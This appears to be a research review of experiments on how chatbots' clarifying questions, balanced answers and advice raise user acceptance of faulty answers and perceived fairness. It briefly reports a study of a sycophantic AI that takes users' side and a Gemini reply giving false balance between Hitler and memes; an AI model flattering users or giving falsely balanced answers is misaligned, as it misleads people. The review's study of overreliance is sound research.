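1. The instructions gave three requirements. The lock had to include a keypad, someone had to install it within a week, and a neighbour had to be able to get in for eleven daily visits to a cat.
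2. The chatbot asked how the person wanted the lock fitted. They could do it themselves, though it would be their problem if the door stuck, or they could pay for someone to visit.
3. Suppose the person chose to do it themselves. The correct paragraph recommended this, at no cost, and said the work could be finished within five days.
4. The faulty paragraph also recommended doing it themselves at no cost, but added: "The mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive."

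This paragraph gave the correct delivery time, so anyone who compared it with the instructions could find the mistake without opening a source. In other versions of the scenario, the recommended lock came without its keypad, or the neighbour's entry code lasted seven days instead of eleven.

The researchers had language models write the paragraphs in advance, so both groups saw the same mistakes. If the chatbot had asked about a matter of taste, the paragraph followed the person's choice. If it hadn't asked, the program picked one of the two options at random.

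After reading an answer, people either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the chatbot. The researchers promised participants a £0.20 bonus for careful answers but never mentioned errors. They chose broken requirements rather than false facts as the errors after a pilot with 21 people, in which six identified a broken requirement and only one a false fact.

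### More acceptance without better judgment

People who had answered the chatbot's clarifying questions felt better understood, spent less time on its answers and accepted more of them. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4* |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3* |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1* |
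| Time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds* |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds* |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76%* |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52%* |
| Faulty answers whose mistake people named | 38% | 30% |

People who were asked clarifying questions also spent less time reviewing correct answers (53 seconds, compared with 76), so finding fewer mistakes doesn't fully explain their shorter review time. However, the researchers didn't count the time these people spent answering the questions, when they may have done some of the thinking that the other group did while reading.

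Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so people became more accepting but hardly any better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study judgments of this kind, separates these two changes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

H is the share of correct answers that people accept, F is the share of faulty answers they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The measure d′ is 0 when people can't tell correct answers from faulty ones, and rises as they get better at it. The measure c is 0 when people lean towards neither accepting nor rejecting answers, and negative when they lean towards accepting.

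Rough calculations from the group averages in the table give a d′ of 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The value of c falls from 0 to −0.38, a clear shift towards acceptance.

A shift like this does most harm when a chatbot is often wrong. In the experiment, two-thirds of the answers were faulty, and people made good decisions (accepting a correct answer or asking for changes to a faulty one) about 61% of the time without questions and 57% with them. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would make good decisions 61% of the time without questions and 73% with them, because the questions would mostly reduce requests to change correct answers.

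Even with a reliable chatbot, though, people would accept a larger share of its mistakes. The number of mistakes they accept depends on the error rate e and the share of faulty answers they accept, W:

$$\text{accepted mistakes per answer} = e \times W$$

Since W rose from 0.39 to 0.52, clarifying questions would have to reduce the error rate by a quarter to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. A chatbot that got 40 of 100 answers wrong without asking questions would have to get no more than 30 wrong when it asked them. The experiment can't show whether real questions achieve this, because the researchers fixed the number of mistakes in advance.

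General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. But when the researchers asked directly, 81% of those who had answered the assistant's questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more. People may have trusted a particular recommendation more without changing their view of the assistant. They may also be poor judges of what affected them.

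### Did people overlook more mistakes?

Participants who saw no clarifying questions requested changes to 61% of the faulty answers but named the planted mistake in only 38%. Some of their other requests were about taste.

Clarifying questions reduced these requests based on preference from 19% to 11% of all answers, which could account for up to about half of the overall rise in acceptance. The share of faulty answers whose mistake people named also fell from 38% to 30%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Comparing the two groups therefore shows that people accepted more faulty answers after clarifying questions, but not conclusively that they overlooked more mistakes.

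The evidence for this is stronger within the group that answered questions. These people saw one answer with a mistake in a decision the chatbot had asked about, and another with a mistake in the decision it hadn't asked about.

| | No questions | Questions, mistake in a decision asked about | Questions, mistake in the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
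| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the mistake in a request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later reported having noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant in the first three rows. Compared with those who saw no questions, people named the mistake about as often where the chatbot hadn't asked, but much less often where it had. The question about fitting the lock wasn't about the deadline, but it seems to have made people feel that everything about installation was settled.

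Before the experiment, Zheng and colleagues had considered that the opposite might happen, since a question might draw attention to a subject and lead people to examine it more closely. They interpret the result through grounding theory, in which people stop checking once they believe the other side has understood well enough. The effect was narrower than that theory might suggest, because people remained as alert as before to mistakes in the decision the chatbot had not asked about, though they reviewed every type of answer more quickly.

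### The exchange or the personalised answer?

Some of the rise in perceived understanding was justified, because the chatbot had more information about the people it had questioned. After questions, two of the three paragraphs followed the person's stated preference. Without questions, the program chose all the options at random, so an average of one and a half paragraphs would match.

The same fact makes the cause of the extra acceptance uncertain. Answering a question may have made people feel that a decision was settled, or they may have relaxed because the paragraph recommended what they wanted. Either way, people would miss more mistakes in the decisions the chatbot asked about, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Zheng and colleagues think both contributed. They suggest that personalisation explains much of why people kept the faulty paragraphs, while the exchange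 explains why they felt less need to double-check the answer as a whole.

People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options. This could explain the shorter review time, but it doesn't readily explain why people felt less need to check.

Research on travel websites that predates chatbots suggests that the exchange of questions and answers can itself affect users. Gretzel (2004), in *Consumer Responses to Preference Elicitation Processes in Destination Recommendation Systems*, had 401 people use a system that recommended places for a spring break holiday. The form in which the system measured preferences affected their responses more than the content of its questions, which mattered little. Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2006), in *Persuasion in Recommender Systems*, found that people took the relevance, transparency, length and effort of the questioning as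 signs of its value, and that this influenced how well they thought the recommendation fit them. Neither study tested whether people overlooked mistakes.

Two more groups would separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of personalisation in chatbots. In one, the chatbot would ask its questions and then ignore the replies. In the other, it would ask nothing and follow preferences that people had entered in a form beforehand. The first group should miss more mistakes than people who saw no questions if the exchange matters, and the second should if personalisation matters.

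Participants in the experiment also faced no consequences for a bad decision about the lock or the apartment, and people might read more carefully if the consequences were real. Most participants described themselves as careful users of AI, with 143 of the 180 saying they always or often compared options and checked details.

### Whether questions improve the answers

Other experiments found that people liked what chatbots produced after asking questions. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) had 65 people request short documents, ranging from a letter to parents at a school robotics club to a letter divorcing a cat. A language model asked each person three questions, then wrote one document using the replies and another using only the original request. People saw the two side by side, unlabeled and in random order.

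People preferred the document based on their replies in 41 of 71 cases, preferred the other document in 25, and had no preference in five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028). In 36 cases, people then had the model revise one or both documents. After the revisions, they still preferred the document based on their replies by 18 to 13, but that difference could have been chance. Much of the benefit of asking questions may therefore be that it saves people a round of corrections.

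The comparison also favoured the questions in two ways. The program told the model to include "creative original insights" when it used the replies, but not when it wrote the other document. People could also recognise the document that contained their own replies, even though the documents had no labels.

In an experiment in Tix's (2024) dissertation, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, the questions made 74% of people think about their request in ways they hadn't before, and 64% felt that the AI was more engaged with their problem. Tix argued that people get better results when they engage critically with an AI than when they accept its output passively. Clarifying questions may encourage critical engagement before the answer arrives but discourage it afterwards, since Zheng and colleagues found that people then spent less time reading.

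A clarifying question only improves an answer if the user's reply is right. If the reply is wrong, a chatbot that follows it will give a personalised but wrong answer. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a product search system that asked questions to narrow down the options. People were willing to answer between 11 and 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. But 12% to 17% of their replies contradicted the description of the product they were looking for.

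The quality of the question also matters. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web on set topics and bookmark the pages they considered relevant. Some saw an ordinary search page, while others also saw questions the researchers wrote to be good, middling or poor. For someone researching the city of Bellevue in Washington State, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

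| | No questions | Only good questions | Only poor questions | A question with every search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.65 | 3.00 | 3.17–3.32 |
| Rated the experience helpful | 25% | 72% | 22% | 52–62% |
| Time on the task | 67 seconds | 90 seconds | 69 seconds | 102–109 seconds |
| Pages bookmarked | 3.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.6–5.1 |
| Relevant pages bookmarked | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2–2.5 |

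The last column gives ranges because the researchers reported separate figures for sessions that included a good, a middling or a poor question. People were slower and less satisfied when every search came with a question than when they saw only good questions. They found about 0.033 relevant pages per second with only good questions, 0.028 with no questions, and 0.020 to 0.023 with a question on every search.

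The bookmarks also show a pattern like the one in the chatbot experiment. With only good questions, people saved more relevant pages but also more irrelevant ones. The share that was relevant stayed at 51%, so they were not choosing any better. This is weak evidence, because the differences in bookmarks were not statistically significant and people with good questions ran more searches, which gave them more pages to choose from.

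Time on each page of results is harder to interpret. People spent an average of 47 seconds on a page when they saw no questions and between 18 and 37 seconds when they did, which resembles the shorter review times after a chatbot's questions. But they looked at more pages in total, and they examined a page for longer after a good question than after a poor one. So good questions did not simply make people careless in web search. Search users still have to choose from a list of links, while chatbot users can accept a recommendation without comparing options.

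### Feeling understood

The case for asking clarifying questions is clearest in health conversations, because people often don't know which details matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given all the details. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the models, performance fell by more than half.

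Sayres and colleagues at Google trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about a person's situation. In the main experiment, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order. The trained version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies and the ordinary one in 8%. People rated the trained version as more helpful, better tailored to them and better at understanding their goals, but they had no clear preference when asked which they would rather use in future.

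The trained version also had a different layout, with its questions in one column and its best current answer in another, so the ratings reflect both the training and the layout. Sayres and colleagues had introduced the layout because people in an earlier round overlooked questions within long answers, and only one in ten directly answered them. One person thought the questions were rhetorical.

In another round, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One person compared it to talking to a doctor and felt more confident because "it wants to know more before jumping right into an answer". That confidence may be justified if the questions improve the answer, but none of these studies assessed whether the medical information was correct, so people's ratings can't show whether they trusted the chatbot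 too much.

The wording around a question can make a chatbot seem more capable too. In *Linguistic-Based Reflection on Trust Calibration in Conversations with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Belosevic and Buschmeier (2024) showed 32 students exchanges in which a chatbot tutor responded to a mathematics problem. The students rated how much they agreed that the tutor could help, on a scale from 1 to 4. Tutors that replied directly scored 1.93. Those that acknowledged the problem and asked for clarification scored 2.98, and those that used words such as "understand" with a follow-up question scored 3.23.

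A program can write "I understand" without understanding anything, so the highest score is a reason for concern. But the students rated only one statement, which was about help, not trust. They may also have had good reason to think that a tutor who asks questions helps more than one who just replies.

Asking users to confirm a request doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) asked workers in Germany to use a chatbot to request a business trip. One version submitted the request as soon as it had the details. The other first showed the details and asked the person to confirm them. Among the 462 people in the analysis, ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly between the versions, though a test of all five ratings together found a small difference (p = 0.047).

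A confirmation prompt asks people to check what the chatbot has already worked out, whereas a clarifying question asks for new information. The confirmation prompt could reduce overreliance by showing the user a mistake, such as a wrong date, just before the chatbot acts on it. But people could also get used to clicking "yes" without checking. The experiment can't show which happens, because the researchers didn't plant any wrong details.

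### Which experiments could have detected overreliance

A study can detect overreliance only if it records what people do with answers whose correctness the researchers know. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people rely on chatbots when searching for information, combines measures of how people's accuracy varies with the chatbot's, how often they choose the same answer as the chatbot, and how much they check when it is right and when it is wrong. By this standard, most research on the benefits of clarifying questions could not have found a harmful effect on reliance.

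| Experiment | Did the researchers know which answers were wrong? | Measure of acceptance | Measure of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Answers used unchanged | Review time and sources opened |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes, for the relevance of pages | Bookmarks | Time on results pages |
| Tix | No | Choice between two documents | None |
| Sayres and colleagues | No | None | None |
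| Belosevic and Buschmeier | No | None | None |
| Hennekeuser and colleagues | No | None | None |

The benefits in these studies can occur alongside overreliance. In the experiment with planted mistakes, both satisfaction and acceptance of faulty answers rose.

### Ways to keep people checking

Zheng and colleagues propose three remedies but tested none of them. One is to show users what the conversation has settled. Next to the recommendation about fitting the lock, the chatbot could note that it had followed the buyer's preference but had not checked the delivery time against the deadline. They warn that marking a whole subject as "covered" might make matters worse, since people already seem to treat a subject as closed once the chatbot has asked about it.

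The nearest test of this idea suggests that such cues may change attitudes more than behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface where people can ask an AI about academic research and see the claims in its answer linked to evidence. In an experiment with 26 people, the interface lowered trust in the language model but had no significant effect on reliance. One explanation the researchers consider is that people became warier of the model but trusted the transparent interface around it. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in reliance. It did not involve clarifying questions.

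Another proposal is for the chatbot to check its own answer more thoroughly on the subjects it has asked about, where users are least likely to catch a mistake. This doesn't depend on changing anyone's habits. People accepted 60% of faulty answers on those subjects, compared with 39% when the chatbot had asked no questions. The extra checks would have to remove about 35% of the mistakes to bring the number that people accept down to the level without questions.

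The remaining proposal is to make users think again after they get an answer. A chatbot that had recommended a lock could ask the buyer to compare the delivery time with the deadline before ordering. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompting people to deliberate reduced their overreliance on other kinds of AI advice, though they liked the systems less. Developers who judge a chatbot by satisfaction ratings might therefore remove prompts that reduce overreliance.

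Such a prompt would probably have to name the requirement. At the end of the experiment, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked people whether they had noticed it. People had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they reported noticing the mistake, 90% of those where they reported only suspecting that something was wrong, and 92% of those where they reported noticing nothing. Some people may have exaggerated their suspicions, since they reported them after hearing the explanation. Still, a general warning to be careful seems unlikely to help someone who can't tell which part of the answer to doubt.

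## Studies of balanced answers and perceived fairness

A chatbot that presents both sides of a question can seem fair, and users may then assume it is also well informed. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether balanced answers cause overtrust. Researchers have measured whether people approve of such answers, see a political slant in them or trust the chatbot more. Most of this work uses questions with no agreed answer, so it can't show what level of trust would be excessive.

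### Three kinds of question

On some questions, people can agree about the facts and still disagree because they hold different values. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), the political economist Andrew Hall gives the example of whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A balanced answer suits this question, but a user could still overtrust it by assuming it includes the best argument on each side when the chatbot has left one out.

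Other questions are factual but unsettled, such as whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. A balanced answer to such a question is accurate only if it conveys how strong the evidence is on each side. Two paragraphs of equal length may suggest that the evidence is evenly split when most of it supports one side.

Giving a balanced answer is misleading when the evidence is settled, a problem journalists call false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) illustrates this with a remark that treats Barack Obama's birthplace as an open question, although the evidence shows that he was born in Hawaii. Someone who comes away from a chatbot's answer thinking that Obama may have been born in Kenya has trusted it too much, even if the answer sounded fair.

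### Whether people prefer neutral answers

The largest study of perceived slant is about disputes over values. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 language models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

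The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. Harrison reports that the new answers used words such as "complex" and "sides" more often, and that people found them better and less biased and were more likely to trust them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who became modestly more interested in using the models.

Hall later wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. This is weaker evidence than the results from the neutrality prompt, because people may call an answer unslanted when they already like it.

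In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared balanced answers with one-sided answers and with models' default answers. They took 200 questions on 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, from Reddit posts. Each of 7,434 people gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

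| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Balanced answers raised approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lowered it by 0.03 on the liberal side, compared with GPT-5.4's default. Their short, fixed format may have caused some of this change.

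Stray and colleagues propose that a politically neutral answer is one that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level available:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \,|s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer y, and 𝒫 is the set of answers for which no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. An answer that both sides approve of equally can therefore still fail to meet the definition. On average in the table, Grok's default pleased both sides about equally, but the balanced answer pleased both of them more. Balanced answers met the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%.

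The definition measures only acceptance, so two opposed groups could both approve of an answer that contains a factual error. Stray and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing.

Some people reject balance even on questions of value. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". But overall, only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones.

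### What people count as fair

When Stray and colleagues asked about fairness instead of approval, participants rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as balanced ones. The average rating was at most 2% lower for the balanced answers.

People can also see a flattering AI as objective. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), some participants used an AI that tended to take their side and others used one that didn't. The first group mentioned the AI's objectivity or lack of bias in 7% of their comments and the second group in 8%, which was not a significant difference. If perceived fairness depends this little on actual balance, the greater risk may be that users mistake agreement for fairness.

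Fairness is also hard to separate from trust in these ratings. Stray and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the model and whether the answer was fair, unbiased and inclusive of their view, and the responses were strongly correlated. A balanced answer might make a model seem more trustworthy in general, or people who like an answer may rate it highly on everything. The researchers did not ask people to rate the model's knowledge.

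A smaller experiment measured trust after a whole conversation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss with GPT-3.5 chatbots whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One chatbot gave an argument on each side, another always agreed with the participant and a third always disagreed.

| Chatbot | Trust (1–7) | Participants who changed their position |
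|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

Participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot significantly less than the others, yet it changed the most minds. The balanced chatbot's high rating may partly reflect the questionnaire, which measured impartiality as part of trust. Song and colleagues chose the topic because it has no definitive answer, which also means nobody can say which group trusted its chatbot too much.

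People can be more willing to accept a chatbot's arguments when it seems neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against the person's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The loss of trust did harm here because ChatGPT was correcting errors. Seeming neutral would presumably also help a chatbot persuade people of an error, but the experiment didn't test that. It also changed what people were told about the model, not how balanced its answers were.

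In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), most people who used a chatbot for voting advice thought it compared the parties in a balanced way, and few interviewees questioned whether its claims were true. One interviewee had accepted its recommendations without question until someone reminded them that it could be wrong. That person trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent, so its perceived balance may have had little to do with their trust.

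### Two-sided messages from human speakers

Psychologists have long studied whether speakers gain credibility by mentioning the other side. The main meta-analysis, O'Keefe (1999), combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. The effect depended on whether the speaker refuted the opposing arguments and whether the message was an advertisement. The table compares two-sided messages with one-sided ones.

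| Two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Not an advertisement, opposing arguments refuted | Higher | Higher |
| Not an advertisement, opposing arguments left standing | No significant difference | Lower |
| Advertisement, opposing arguments refuted | No significant difference (few studies) | No significant difference (few studies) |
| Advertisement, opposing arguments left standing | Higher | No significant difference |

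A chatbot's balanced answer about the death penalty is closest to the second row, because it presents both sets of arguments without refuting either. If that comparison holds, balance would not make the chatbot more credible. But the speakers in these studies were arguing for one side, while a chatbot giving a balanced answer recommends neither. Failing to persuade would not be a defect in such an answer, and having no side to defend might make the chatbot more credible.

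The results for advertisements may apply better to shopping advice. People expect a seller to hide a product's faults, so admitting one could make the seller seem honest. A chatbot that recommends the Model A lock but mentions its short battery life might likewise gain credibility, and the buyer might be less inclined to check the delivery date. Users who expect a chatbot to be politically slanted could react similarly to a balanced answer. This would fit the Republicans' response to the neutrality prompt, but they may have liked the new answers simply because these included more of their own views.

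Any such effect is likely to be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including the choice between one-sided and two-sided messages, and found small average differences in persuasiveness. Neither this review nor the meta-analysis examined whether audiences gave speakers more credibility than they deserved.

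### How developers train and test even-handedness

Anthropic trains Claude to give balanced answers. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that since early 2024 the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that match written descriptions of character. In one of these descriptions, Claude discusses different perspectives on topics such as abortion "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Anthropic also puts similar instructions in the system prompt, the text that Claude receives before each conversation on the company's website.

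Anthropic tests whether a model treats political views evenly by giving it two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as for essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A second model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful and well argued, whether each acknowledges opposing views, and whether the first model refused either request. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

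A model can score high for even-handedness without giving balanced answers, because two equally forceful one-sided essays would pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97%, but acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4, which scored 66% and acknowledged them in 31% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt, which asks for balance, and tested Gemini and GPT-5 without one, so the comparison may favour Claude.

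OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed signs of political bias, but that figure includes conversations that have nothing to do with politics.

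OpenAI writes that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people "trust ChatGPT to be objective", and Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. However, neither company's test measures any effect on users. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups, but these sessions collect opinions and don't test whether people rely on answers they should doubt.

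Model graders may not be a reliable substitute for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, but Hall objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also used a model as judge, applying Anthropic's criteria to answers in different languages.

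### Does RLHF produce balanced answers?

There is no direct evidence that ordinary RLHF makes chatbots give balanced answers. Anthropic's character training uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards responses that fit written traits rather than responses that human raters choose. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) also shows that developers can deliberately train for neutral answers. To show that human preferences have this effect, researchers would need to compare the same model's answers to contested questions before and after RLHF.

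It is a reasonable inference that they could. In the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, a one-sided answer scored about 0.06 higher than a balanced one among people who agreed with it, but 0.21 lower among people who didn't. If a share q of raters agree with the one-sided answer, it has the higher average approval only when

$$0.06\,q > 0.21\,(1-q), \quad \text{or } q > 0.78$$

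Unless nearly four in five raters are on the same side, balanced answers get higher average approval than one-sided ones. This is a rough guide, because RLHF uses choices between answers instead of approval ratings, and reward models that score vague answers higher may not do the same for balanced ones.

The wording of a prompt can change how directly a model answers. For *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high school student asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 50 subjective questions, such as "Is remote work better than office work?" A model scored the answers from 0 for a direct answer to 4 for one that avoided commitment, on a scale that does not separate explicit hedges from balance. The average score was 2.38 when the prompt invited nuance, 1.59 with no instruction and 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer. The student suggests that human raters rewarded caution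 during RLHF, but did not test this.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had removed the qualifiers only because the user had asked for none, and that this "was misleading". In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models told to answer yes or no almost always did, with occasional exceptions on abortion and LGBT rights.

The length allowed for an answer also affects its balance. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* re-examined a Washington Post test that had limited ChatGPT to 30 words. Without the limit, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without the test's entire system prompt it fell to 34%. The same chatbot may take a side when the user words the request differently, so a balanced answer is weak evidence that the chatbot has assessed the question and found it open.

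Models can also give neutral answers when told to take a side. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) assigned one model to agree with controversial statements, another to disagree and a third to be diplomatic. On sensitive topics, the responses sometimes became non-committal whatever the assignment. This shows that released models lean towards neutrality on such topics, but it doesn't identify which stage of training is responsible.

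### How often chatbots give false balance

In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave a notorious example of false balance. When asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, it replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide, according to Hall. Google quickly fixed the fault, but Hall argues that developers still need to test whether models can distinguish settled questions from contested ones. Users may consider a factually wrong answer neutral or an accurate one biased.

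Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether chatbots give falsely balanced answers when a user doubts established science. The study covered 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open-weight models, with user messages ranging from neutral to strongly sceptical. False balance was rare throughout. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus in reply to strongly sceptical messages as in reply to neutral ones.

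The exceptions matter more for safety. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened when the user was sceptical. In five-turn conversations about climate change, its corrections of myths grew firmer under pressure, but its statements of basic facts became less assertive, which a single-question test would have missed.

Cheon studied models' answers but did not measure readers' beliefs. Researchers could test whether balanced answers affect overtrust by showing people the same factual claims, including one planted error, in a balanced answer and in a one-sided one. They would then ask how well informed the chatbot seemed and record who accepted the error and who checked it. On a settled question, they could also ask how strong people thought the evidence was for each side, since a reader might notice every false detail and still believe that experts are divided.

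## Experiments on other causes of overtrust in chatbots

Hedges, questions and balance are only some of the features of a chatbot's reply that can affect trust. The reply also gives people an answer they might not have had, and it may be friendly, flattering or tailored to them. Experiments on these other features help researchers judge how large the effects of hedges and questions are. They also help identify what researchers could mistake for those effects, since a chatbot that hedges and asks questions is often friendly too.

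### An answer where people would have had none

Access to an AI's answers can nearly stop people from admitting that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some people also had access to the answers of Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. For example, it answered that the heroine of an Italian comedy drives a Fiat 500, when she drives a Toyota Aygo. The researchers wanted the advice to be bad because following good advice would have been sensible.

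In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with AI. A tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer, so the experiments don't show whether people with AI also hedged less.

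The other three experiments also measured how many questions people got right. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| Advice and payment | Without AI: declined / right / wrong | With AI: declined / right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment | 17 / 28 / 55 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| On request, payment explained once | 21 / 33 / 46 | 2 / 17 / 81 |
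| On request, no payment (repeat) | 32 / 28 / 40 | 2 / 11 / 87 |
| On request, payment with reminders | 41 / 27 / 32 | 8 / 16 / 76 |
| Always shown, no payment | 35 / 27 / 38 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| Always shown, payment with reminders | 39 / 27 / 34 | 7 / 14 / 79 |

Without payment, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right on average, compared with 27.5% for people working alone. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI must have led some of them to give up answers that would have been right. The effect was about the same when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in AI summaries above search results.

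People with AI were also far more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it on a scale from 0 to 100. The group without AI gave more "I don't know" responses, but these explain little of the gap. Even if everyone who gave such a response had reported zero confidence, the group's other answers would have averaged only about 36. With payment, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

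These results don't show that AI is worse than other sources of wrong answers, because no group got the same answers from a person or a website. They may also overstate the harm from current chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the question about the heroine's car but often got the other questions right. Nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

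### What paying for accuracy changed

Payment made people with AI more careful, but they still accepted far too much. In the paid groups, a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10 and declining cost nothing. For someone with a probability p of being right, the expected gain from answering is

$$0.10\,p - 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10\,(2p-1)$$

Answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above one-half. People with AI were right on 15% to 17% of the questions they attempted, so they lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over six questions. People without AI lost an average of 3 to 8 cents, and anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

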